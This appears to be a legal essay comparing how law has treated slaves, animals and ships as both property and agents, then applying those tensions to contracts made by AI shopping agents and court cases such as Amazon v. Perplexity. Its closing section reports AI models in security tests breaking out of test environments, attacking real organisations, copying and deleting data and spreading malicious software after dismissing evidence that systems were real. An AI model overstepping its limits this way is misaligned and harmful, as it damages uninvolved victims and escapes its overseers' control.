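Holmes's best evidence was the leased ship. Suppose an owner leases out a ship, and the lessee's captain causes a collision. The owner is not at fault and owes nothing personally, yet a court can sell the ship to pay for the damage. But someone injured by a careless driver cannot have the horse and carriage sold if the driver hired them from a stable. Holmes thought only the old habit of treating a ship as a wrongdoer could explain the difference.

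The need to secure payment explains at least part of why the law holds ships liable. A careless driver probably lives nearby, while a ship and everyone responsible for it may soon leave port. Owners can also usually get an arrested ship released by posting a bond, which fits the idea that the ship guarantees payment better than the idea that the ship is guilty. In *The China*, Swayne traced the rule to medieval trading customs that treated the ship as a source of payment, and did not mention revenge.

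Holmes admitted that the link between deodands and collisions only seemed "most likely" to him. The medieval evidence fits his theory rather badly. Jurors who blamed rocks to save a ship from forfeiture were trying to protect its owner, not to take revenge on a dangerous object. Kirton-Darling cites the historian Geoffrey MacCormack, who doubts that juries thought deodands were evil.

Holmes also saw an echo of the old surrender of slaves and animals in an 1851 act of Congress, which let shipowners limit their liability to the value of the ship and its freight, the payment for carrying the cargo. If a ship and its freight were worth $60,000 and a collision did $100,000 of damage, the victims would be $40,000 short. As in Rome, an owner who had known about the fault could lose this protection. Courts measured the ship's value after the accident, so if it sank, the victims might get almost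 nothing, much like a Roman victim when the slave died before trial. But Congress had a modern reason for the limit, because it thought merchants should risk only what they had put into a voyage.

### From pirate ships to family cars

American governments also use lawsuits against things to take property connected with crime, a practice called civil forfeiture. The property is often the named defendant, and the government does not have to convict the owner.

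In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), a company had leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico. The police found marijuana on board and seized the yacht, and the company learned of this only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. Justice Douglas noted in dissent that, as far as the Court knew, the police had found only one marijuana cigarette. The majority discussed deodands and the piracy cases and allowed Puerto Rico to keep the yacht. It reasoned that the threat of forfeiture might make leasing companies choose customers more carefully. But it suggested that it might decide differently if an owner had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime.

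In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines applied to a forfeiture even if the property itself was considered the offender. Richard Austin had sold two grams of cocaine, and the government wanted his mobile home and his car repair shop. If the property was the offender, taking it was arguably not a fine on Austin. The Court rejected this argument because forfeiture of this kind punished the owner at least in part.

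Three years later, in *Bennis v. Michigan*, the Court heard the case of an owner who had done nothing wrong. Tina Bennis and her husband owned an old Pontiac that had cost them $600. He had sex with a prostitute in it, and a Michigan court declared the car a public nuisance and ordered its forfeiture. Tina Bennis wanted her half of its value. The Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four, relying on *The Palmyra*, *The Malek Adhel* and *Calero-Toledo*.

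Justice Kennedy, in dissent, accepted the old ship cases because the owners were often half a world away, but he thought cars were different because the authorities could usually find and prosecute whoever was responsible. His objection is strong, since Michigan knew where to find both owners and had already convicted the husband. Holmes's theory therefore seems to explain *Bennis* better than it explains the ship cases, because the Court applied the rule to a car in Detroit even though the practical reason for suing ships was missing.

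The majority could still justify forfeiture as a deterrent, since an owner who may lose a car has more reason to watch how others use it. Deterrence works better on a leasing company that can vet its customers than on a wife who does not know what her husband is doing.

The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 created an innocent-owner defence for most federal cases. Owners can keep their property if they prove they did not know about the crime, or did all they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. People who acquired the property after the crime must meet a different test. The defence does not cover forfeitures under state law, so it would not have helped Tina Bennis.

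Alabama had its own innocent-owner defence, but it took Halima Culley about twenty months to get her car back that way. The police had seized the car in 2019 after stopping her son in it and finding marijuana. Culley argued that the state should have given her an early hearing on whether it could hold the car while the case continued.

In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Culley, holding that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate, earlier one. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, warned that police forces that keep the proceeds have a financial reason to seize cars and hold on to them. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that no separate hearing was required, but doubted whether the old cases about ships and customs duties could justify the way governments now use forfeiture.

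## The contradictions that recur, and whether they were real

Eight tensions in legal doctrine recur when the law treats the same being or thing as both property and an agent. One is that owners lose property because of what someone or something else did. Tina Bennis lost her half of a Pontiac because of what her husband had done in it, and Roman slave owners, French pig farmers and American shipowners had lost property in much the same way. Caps on liability, surrender, compensation and legal fictions eased many of these tensions.

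| Contradiction | Slaves in Rome | Slaves under the Code Noir and in Louisiana | Slaves in the common-law South | Animals | Objects and ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The penalty falls on the owner | Surrender capped the loss | Surrender; payment for some executed slaves under the Code Noir | Many colonies and states paid for executed slaves | Surrender in Rome; seldom any relief when a court hanged the animal | Low jury valuations; later, a defence for innocent owners |
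| 2. The victim has no one to sue | The owner answered for the slave | The owner answered for the slave | Often no remedy; statutes helped in a few states | The owner answered, in England only if he knew of the danger | Lawsuits against ships; in England, no claim for a death until 1846 |
| 3. A being without capacity makes binding deals | Lawsuits against the master; the fiction that the slave was free | Masters answered for deals they ordered, entrusted or gained from | Courts treated the slave as the owner's agent | Does not arise | Does not arise |
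| 4. A fund is the owner's in law and the agent's in practice | Separate accounts for the peculium | Peculium, though creditors had lost their claim on it by 1825 | No device; savings depended on the owner | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| 5. Obedience to the owner conflicts with obedience to the law | An owner who gave the order lost the cap; jurists disagreed about excusing the slave | An owner who gave the order lost the right of surrender in Louisiana | The owner answered for what he ordered | Does not arise | Does not arise |
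| 6. It is unclear whose knowledge counts | An owner who knew and could have prevented the harm lost the cap | Louisiana mostly avoided the question by asking only about orders | Courts looked at the owner's knowledge and sometimes the slave's | The owner's knowledge decided most English cases | Ignorance rarely protected an owner before modern statutes |
| 7. There are duties without rights | No real relief | A right to complain, rarely effective | Some protection at trial and against murder | Only where courts treated animals as culprits | Only in the language of guilt |
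| 8. Liability attaches to a body that can be sold, shared or destroyed | Liability passed to a new owner and ended if the slave died before trial | Auction of the surrendered slave to pay the victim | Owners could sell accused people out of state; compensation made this less tempting | Same rules in Rome as for slaves | A bond could replace the ship; little remained if it sank |

### Where the losses went

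None of these devices made a loss disappear. Suppose a slave, animal or thing worth 60 did 100 of harm without its owner's knowledge. A Roman owner could surrender the slave or ox and lose 60, leaving the victim 40 short. Louisiana divided the loss in the same way, apart from the cost of the auction. In most of the common-law South, an owner whose slave had not been working for him at the time lost nothing, and the victim bore all 100. An English dog owner also lost nothing. If a cart killed someone, its owner could lose 60 as a deodand, and the victim's family usually received none of it.

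The historian Walter Johnson (1997), in *Inconsistency, Contradiction, and Complete Confusion*, notes that some Southern courts also made a slaveholder pay for an accused slave's lawyer, even when the slaveholder was the alleged victim.

Roman buyers had some protection against liability that came with a slave. The aediles, the magistrates in charge of the markets, required sellers to announce whether a slave was a runaway or still subject to a noxal claim. According to *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso 2018), a buyer who had not been warned could cancel the sale even if the seller had not known of the problem. Under the ordinary law of sale, the seller's knowledge mattered.

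### Deals and knowledge

The difficulties over deals, funds and unlawful orders arose only for enslaved people, because only they could negotiate, save money or understand that an order broke the law. A late first-century CE tablet from Roman London records the sale of a girl called Fortunata, with a warranty against defects. The buyer, Vegetus, was a slave of Montanus, who was a slave of the emperor. Fortunata therefore legally belonged to the emperor, although he probably did not know about her.

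At Puteoli, a port near Naples, an enslaved man named Hesicus lent 10,000 sesterces to a grain dealer while his master was away. He later took over the lease of the warehouse space that held the dealer's pledged wheat, and the other party to the lease was also enslaved. Pelloso explains that Roman law made such dealings workable by separating debt from liability, so that the slave owed the money but the creditor sued the master. A note like Andrew Shaw's was void in North Carolina, but it would have given a Roman lender a claim on the borrower's peculium, the property a master let a slave manage.

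Because enslaved people could not testify against white people, white witnesses repeated what enslaved people had said. In an 1856 Louisiana case, the buyer and seller of a man named Henry disputed who should bear the loss after he ran away. An auctioneer recalled that Henry had looked sulky, said he had a wife in town, and insisted that he "would not be sold in the country." Johnson uses the case to argue that enslaved people helped shape the law.

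### The dispute over "human property"

The historian Kenneth Stampp believed the contradiction had no solution. In a 1956 book, which Andrew Fede quotes in *Toward a Solution of the Slave Law Dilemma* (1984), he called it "implicit in the very term 'human property'" and thought it made judges and legislators seem erratic. He still concluded that in law a slave was "less a person than a thing."

The legal scholar Mark Tushnet traced the conflict to Southern society, where a master controlled an enslaved person's whole life, unlike a capitalist employer, who bought only labour. In a 1981 book that Fede criticises, Tushnet argued that slave law contained "two distinct and inconsistent sets of ideas", one based on sentiment and one on the market. A judge could choose whichever set gave the result he wanted, but then had to follow it in later cases or look inconsistent. *Slave Law in the American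 South* (Tushnet, 2003) discusses *State v. Mann* as a conflict between the rigour of the law and the bonds between master and slave.

But the two sets of ideas often appeared in the same argument. In *Young v. Bruton* (1841), a South Carolina judge explained why a buyer should receive the enslaved person named in a contract, not just money. He asked whether anyone could "go to the market, daily, and buy one like him" and listed differences in honesty, intelligence and skill. As Johnson observes, the judge recognised enslaved people as individuals by describing how buyers chose them.

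Fede finds the law much more consistent. In his view, it defined slaves as human property without any rights, and recognised them as people only to give them extra duties and legal disabilities. He argues that judges' remarks about humanity were mostly rhetoric, and that laws restraining masters served what lawmakers saw as the public interest. Johnson describes a contrast that supports this view. Many Southern states denied slaves the legal capacity to accept an offer of freedom in a will, while most let free Black people choose to become slaves, though very few did.

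Pelloso denies that Roman law had a paradox. Roman law sorted people by status, whereas modern readers ask whether a slave had legal capacity. Even a consul, the highest magistrate of the Republic, could own nothing and sue nobody while he was under his father's authority. So by Roman standards it was not strange that a slave could run a business without owning it.

Kurki argues more generally, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, that the most useful legal meaning of "thing" is something that can be owned. A being can therefore be a thing and, for some purposes, a person. An outlaw was neither, because the law did not protect him and nobody could own him. This fits Kurki's theory that personhood is a bundle of separable parts, which Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, describes as a spectrum from full to partial personhood.

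Thomas Morris, whose history of Southern slave law Johnson reviews, sees inconsistency in the law but no deep contradiction. He thinks the law was changing gradually when the Civil War interrupted it. Johnson prefers to describe it as "complete confusion", because lawyers used whatever argument might win their case.

### When punishment cost the owner money

The dispute in Amy's case was over who should bear the loss of her labour, since the court could not imprison her without depriving Hairston of it. A legislature could settle that. Congress could have compensated Hairston without changing anything about her trial, just as Virginia compensated the owners of executed slaves. The case therefore does not prove Stampp right, though it seems to at first.

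Tushnet's two sets of ideas match the lawyers' arguments fairly well, since Howard relied on Hairston's property rights and Gregory on Amy's humanity. They fit Taney's decision less well, because he treated Amy as a person in order to protect the mail, and sentiment had little to do with it. Fede explains the decision better, because the court recognised her as a person in order to send her to prison. But his theory does less to explain why the decision also went against Hairston's interests.

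The comparison with sons helps to explain why Roman masters paid for what their slaves did, since the head of a household owned everything in it. It does not explain why, when somebody killed a slave, the Lex Aquilia awarded the master the slave's highest value in that year. Pelloso notes that the same rule applied to four-footed animals but not to free people.

Under Kurki's theory, one person can be both a criminal defendant and a valuable asset without contradiction. The theory does not settle whether the owner, the taxpayers or other slaveholders should bear the financial loss when the state executes that person.

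### When nobody paid the victim

Louisiana is good evidence against Stampp on this point. Owners there were liable for harm their slaves caused, so slavery alone did not force judges elsewhere to leave victims without a remedy.

Tushnet's 1975 article *The American Law of Slavery, 1810-1860* suggests that the Alabama judges in *Cawthorn v. Deas* were unsure how to think about slaves because the common law had so few rules about them. Louisiana's code avoided some of this uncertainty by giving slaves their own category. It declared them immovable property, although the state's Supreme Court admitted in 1832 that, as men, they could not strictly be immovables in any particular parish.

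The novelty of the problem could plausibly explain a decision in 1835. It is a less convincing explanation for *McConnell v. Hardeman* in 1854, when the judges knew the arguments on both sides and still left McConnell without compensation for his horse. Tushnet's later contrast between sentiment and the market also explains little, because both the man whose corn burned and the man whose workers lit the fire had property to protect.

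These cases also fit Fede's theory poorly. The judges in *Snee v. Trice* recognised that slaves had a will of their own, which spared the master. A looser version, in which courts recognised personhood when it suited slaveholders, fits *Snee* better. But in *Wright* and *Ewing* the victim was enslaved, so a slaveholder lost whichever way the court ruled.

Pelloso's comparison is most persuasive on this point. A Roman creditor could sue a son who was still under his father's authority and win, but could not enforce the judgment, because the son had no property. Creditors therefore had much the same problem with these sons, who were free citizens, as with slaves, and the lawsuits that the praetors allowed against the head of the household helped with both.

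On Kurki's theory, Southern law gave enslaved people one part of personhood, criminal liability, but not another, liability to civil lawsuits.

### Duties without rights

In *State v. Jones* (1821), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a white person could be guilty of murdering a slave. It reasoned that the law could punish slaves for murder only because they were "men and rational beings", so killing one had to be murder as well. In *George v. State* (1859), the same court dismissed such reasoning as "unmeaning twaddle" and held that a slave could not be prosecuted under the common law for raping another slave, because the common law did not deal with slaves at all.

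*Jones* supports Stampp. A court that hanged a slave for murder because he was a rational human being could hardly treat killing him as mere damage to property. The court in *George* avoided this contradiction by holding that the law neither punished the attacker nor protected his victim, a rule that was more consistent but worse for her.

Tushnet attributes the change in Mississippi mainly to a new style of legal reasoning. Earlier judges compared slaves with other people or other property, while later ones treated slavery as a separate branch of law. He also mentions the growing concern with defending slavery against the outside world, which may help explain why the later judges accepted such a harsh result.

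Pelloso points out that Roman citizens had heavy duties too. In the early second century BCE, more than half of them did military service, for about seven years on average, while private slaves did not have to fight. But citizens were members of the community they fought for, and a son became independent when his father died. Enslaved people could hope for freedom but had no right to it, so the comparison with sons is much weaker here than it is for debts.

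Fede and Kurki disagree most sharply about whether slaves had legal rights. Fede thinks it never makes sense to speak of such rights, whereas Kurki thinks American slaves had some. The disagreement depends partly on what a right is. If a right is any protection of a person's interests through somebody else's duty, slaves had one under South Carolina's law of 1740, which Kurki quotes and which fined anyone who wilfully murdered a slave £700. But the law gave slaves no right in the narrower sense of control over somebody else's duty, because they could neither enforce that duty nor waive it. Kurki argues that slaves did have a right in this narrower sense when they could appeal a criminal conviction.

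The rules on confessions and self-defence support Fede's view. According to Johnson, Southern courts accepted that a slave's confession to a white person was voluntary. They also held that slaves lacked the independence to decide to defend themselves, so slaves could not use self-defence to reduce a murder charge to manslaughter. Kurki's theory can describe a defendant who has liabilities but lacks some defences, but it does not explain why courts treated slaves as having enough will to confess and too little to act in self-defence.

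## Deals made by AI agents

Three of the eight tensions arise in deals, when someone without legal capacity makes contracts that bind the owner, manages the owner's money, or knows something the owner does not. All three can also arise when an AI agent trades for its operator, although the agent is software and not a person whom the law has stripped of rights.

AI agents were already shopping in early 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports that OpenAI's first agent, Operator, could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights by clicking and typing in a web browser. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes Buy For Me, a feature Amazon was testing that year that buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that customers soon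 used to shop on Amazon.

Businesses use AI agents too, sometimes without knowing it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that most organisations now contain AI agents that nobody in charge approved. They also report that agents have begun to work across organisations, so one company's agent may deal with another's.

### Whose contract it is

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted in some form, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button that she knows will complete the sale.

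Chesterman points out that the Act achieves this without making the program a legal person. He writes that when an algorithm errs, the law treats it as an extension of its user, who is bound by the error much as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen. The comparison works well for a typing error but less well for an AI agent that picks the supplier and decides what to pay, because a pen doesn't make such decisions.

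Section 10 of the Act lets an individual who makes an error in dealing with someone else's program cancel the result if the program gave her no chance to correct the error and she reports it promptly. But the error has to be her own, so the section would not obviously help someone whose own AI agent had ordered the wrong thing.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used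 the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected.

A business often rents its AI agent from a developer, so who "used" the agent may not be obvious. The guide tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the act by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about each step. In most purchases, that person would be the operator.

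A model law has no force until a country enacts it. In a working draft from May, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expected legislation to take time because lawmakers have other priorities, so they drafted terms that companies could put into their own contracts in the meantime. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, that newer model law should make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts, including the one on automated contracting.

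Both laws avoid the first tension by treating the deal as the operator's own act. Roman judges had to pretend that a slave was free before a creditor could collect from the peculium. Courts applying these laws don't need a similar fiction about an AI agent, because under them the agent was never a party to the deal.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot had told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, as Blycha and colleagues note, and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. If the tribunal had accepted the argument, Moffatt would have had a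 claim only against the chatbot, which owned nothing.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for carelessly giving a customer wrong information, but it did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare.

### Why most lawyers do not call software an agent

The *Restatement of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, requires two persons to consent to an agency relationship, and its commentary describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly. Most writers accept this. A program cannot agree to serve a principal or owe the principal loyalty, and nobody can sue it for exceeding its authority.

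Consent cannot be the whole explanation, because the court in *Chastain v. Bowman* treated Jack as his owners' agent even though, as a slave, he had no choice about serving them. But Jack understood what he was authorised to do, and Alabama's judges later suggested that this understanding might be enough. People disagree about whether an AI system understands anything in that sense, but the question doesn't arise under the *Restatement*, which requires an agent to be a person.

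Some scholars would still apply agency law to software, as Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed in a 2011 book that Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. One attraction is that agency law has rules for an agent who does more than the principal wanted, whereas treating software as a tool makes the user responsible for nearly everything it does.

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform with a $100,000 investment. The user does not say which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask permission, or whether it can hand some of the work to other agents. Lawyers have long dealt with such gaps in instructions to human agents, so the rules of agency law may be useful even if a program is not legally an agent.

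The company that supplies the software can be an agent, because a company is a legal person. In 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. Someone could make a similar argument about a company whose software shops for its customers.

### Fifty chairs or five hundred

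Courts have had little chance to decide who pays when an AI agent buys something its operator did not want. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes an August 2026 opinion in which the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. An example therefore has to rely on general rules.

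A company tells its AI agent to buy 50 office chairs at $100 each. The agent orders 500, and the seller delivers them. The company expected to pay $5,000 but gets a bill for $50,000. If it has to keep the extra 450 chairs, it could resell them for $70 each and lose $13,500. If the seller has to take them back, the seller loses $6,750, because shipping each chair both ways costs $15.

On the tool view, the order is the company's own, so the company owes $50,000 even though it typed "50" and the software changed this to 500.

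On the agency view, the first question is what the agent had actual authority to do. A human assistant told to buy 50 chairs could not reasonably believe that the company wanted 500, and so would lack actual authority to order that many. The company would still owe the full price if the agent had apparent authority, for instance because the company had paid for several earlier orders of 400 or 500 chairs.

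| What the seller could tell | Tool view | Agency view |
|---|---|---|
| The company had always paid for the agent's large orders | Company owes $50,000 | Company owes $50,000 |
| The company had given no sign of how much the agent could order | Company owes $50,000 | Company owes $5,000 at most, and the seller takes back the rest |
| The seller knew that the company wanted only 50 | Seller cannot insist on 500 | Seller cannot insist on 500 |

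The two views give different results only in the middle case, which may be rare. A company that gives an AI agent its trade account and payment details has arguably already told sellers to trust the agent's orders.

Where the difference matters, the seller is worse off under the agency view. A human buyer who exceeded her authority would normally have to compensate the seller, because the law treats her as having promised that she had authority, but an AI agent has no money to pay with. Under the tool view, the company likewise cannot recover its $13,500 from the software. It might have a claim against the developer, which the Model Law leaves to other rules and to any contract between them.

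In the last row, the company is not bound by the order because contract law usually does not let one side take advantage of a mistake it knows the other has made. Article 8, which countries can leave out when they adopt the Model Law, similarly prevents the seller from relying on an order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

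Many operators could fail to meet the first of these conditions. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI agents have exceeded their instructions often enough for a company to foresee this kind of harm, even if it could not predict the particular mistake. They are writing about negligence, but a seller could use the same reasoning under article 8. As these errors become better known, an operator will find it harder to claim that it could not have expected an order for 500 chairs.

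Companies that trade with each other regularly can settle the matter in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice between them can change the result in the chair example. If the contract allows orders of up to 1,000 chairs, an order for 500 is not unexpected under the first definition, which depends only on the limits in the contract. Under the second, the answer would depend on what the parties could reasonably expect from that kind of system, and so on how reliable such agents usually are. Under the third, the order is unexpected because the agent departed from the figure its user had set.

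The third definition favours the buyer, because the buyer knows the agent's settings and the seller probably does not. The draft partly offsets this by requiring each side to set its system to match the contract's limits. If the contract capped orders at 100 chairs and the buyer forgot to enter the cap, the buyer would be in breach.

### Spending limits and signed mandates

An operator can also limit the money that an AI agent can access. Suppose the company had given its agent a prepaid card with $6,000 on it. If the seller had required immediate payment, the card would have been declined and the seller would not have shipped the chairs. But if the seller had delivered first and invoiced later, the company would owe the full $50,000 on the tool view.

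The company can therefore owe more than the card lets the agent spend. A peculium had almost the opposite effect, since it generally capped what the master owed, whatever the slave had agreed to. Some reformers would give operators a similar cap. At present, though, the money on the card is simply the company's. Roman judges had to calculate what a slave owed his master, but nobody has to do this for an agent and its operator, because the agent cannot owe anything, even in the loose sense that the jurists allowed for slaves.

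Consumers have some protection against unauthorised payments, but it fits AI agents poorly. Under US law, a cardholder owes no more than $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Use is unauthorised only if it is by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. If software is not a person, a purchase by the cardholder's own AI agent probably counts as the cardholder's purchase. If a court treated the software like a legal agent, a cardholder who had given it her card details would have trouble denying that it had apparent authority.

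Signed payment mandates change more than a spending limit does, because the seller can see them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses such mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has approved. Users who are present sign for the exact basket and price, while those who will be away sign instructions in advance, such as what to buy and how much to spend. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those instructions.

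With the first kind of mandate, somebody at the company would see 500 chairs on the screen before signing. If she signed anyway, the mistake would be hers, not the software's. The second kind might allow the agent to buy up to 50 chairs for no more than $5,500. A seller who read it would know that the agent had no authority to buy 500, so the company would have a good defence on either view. Such a mandate works somewhat like the notices that Roman masters hung outside their shops.

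A loosely worded mandate could hurt the operator. If the company had signed a mandate for "office chairs, up to $60,000", the seller could use it as proof that an order for 500 chairs was within the limits.

A genuine signature also doesn't prove that the signer had authority. Blycha and colleagues stress that current technical protocols can show that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the system or whether anyone validly gave it authority. If a junior employee with no power to spend $5,000 signed the company's mandate, the signature would be genuine, but the seller would still need to show that the employee had actual or apparent authority.

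### Whose knowledge of a mistake counts

A seller's right to payment can depend on whether it knew about a mistake. If software handled the whole sale, a court has to decide what it means for the company to have known. The best-known case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. Quoine's system then flagged some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little collateral, and bought ether for them to close their positions. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2. Its program had no market data either, so it used a default price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine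 reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known this. No human at either company knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the default price in case the program ran out of data. He had not expected that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and he was not trying to exploit such a buyer. B2C2 won on the contract claim. The majority also thought that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, so Quoine would have lost for that reason too.

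Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought that the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach works even when nobody thought about the problem in advance, but it attributes to the company knowledge that no one there had at the time, which makes automated trades less certain.

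The majority based its rule on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Somebody had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin, but an AI agent built on a large language model may settle on a price that nobody chose. The engineers who trained the model will never have heard of the seller, so the most relevant knowledge might instead be that of whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

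While preparing the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on this point. One suggestion was to look for a party's state of mind in the system's design and the circumstances of its use. Such a rule would count against an operator who told an agent to search for obvious pricing errors and buy before anyone noticed, even if the operator never learned of a particular purchase. UNCITRAL explains that the drafters left the rule out because legal requirements vary so much, and that judges will have to identify the relevant factors themselves.

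AI agents also produce records that closely resemble knowledge. Suppose the chair seller uses an AI agent to process orders, and the agent records in its log that 500 chairs is ten times this customer's usual order. The agent accepts the order anyway, and no employee reads the log. If the agent were a human clerk, the law would normally treat the seller as knowing what she noticed. On the tool view, the software has no knowledge, but the log is still good evidence of what the seller "could reasonably be expected to have known", which is the test in article 8.

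If a rule counted only what employees actually knew, the seller would have a reason not to read its logs. Roman masters had a similar reason not to look closely at a slave's trade.

The buyer's logs could also matter. A principal can approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, but only if he knows the main facts. If the buyer's agent recorded that it had ordered 500 and the company then said nothing for a month, the seller might argue that the company knew of the order and accepted it. That argument is much stronger if the law treats the agent's record as the company's knowledge than if it requires someone at the company to have read the record.

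### Whether a seller must admit a customer's agent

Some sellers do not want to deal with AI agents. Amazon told Perplexity, an AI company, that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's shop. Perplexity later released Comet, a browser with an assistant that could log in to a customer's Amazon account, search for goods and buy them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

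In agency law, the concealed party is usually the principal. Amazon, by contrast, knew whose account was open and whom to charge, but could not tell whether the customer or a program was shopping.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts until the case ended. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed.

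The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the law to an AI agent of this kind, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges held that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person" under the statute, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users of AI agents into criminals. On 10 September the court refused to change its decision, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

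The ruling does not give AI agents a right to enter every online shop. The court said, in a passage McCarthy quotes, that it was deciding only what "access" means in this law, and that Perplexity might still be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for a civil wrong. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its site and filed a new complaint against Perplexity, relying in both cases on contract law rather than hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords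 or payment methods.

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Its point about openness is reasonable, because a seller can hardly set terms for AI agents it cannot recognise. But a delivery app is a business that approaches the restaurant on its own behalf, while under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the customer is the one visiting Amazon. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the issue, since it is developing its own shopping agents.

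The tool view may expose customers to lawsuits. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users, since they are the ones accessing its site. The message that Muse's users saw in September described the agent's visit as a breach of conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

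## Harm done by AI agents and who can be made to answer

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to break into fictional targets and told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* counted four such cases. One model copied user data in bulk from a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put harmful software online that ran on 15 outside systems.

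In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. But by September the company thought that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to finish their task. Researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

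OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment in July and entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents.

Several parties could be liable for harm of this kind. The developer built the model and tested it without its usual safeguards, and in Anthropic's cases an outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. A victim with weak security might receive less compensation because it was partly to blame. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that is not an admission of legal liability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident with Mythos 5. The model had been given internet access deliberately in that incident, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so nobody could blame a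 set-up error.

### Who has sued

The main lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in come from other parties. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

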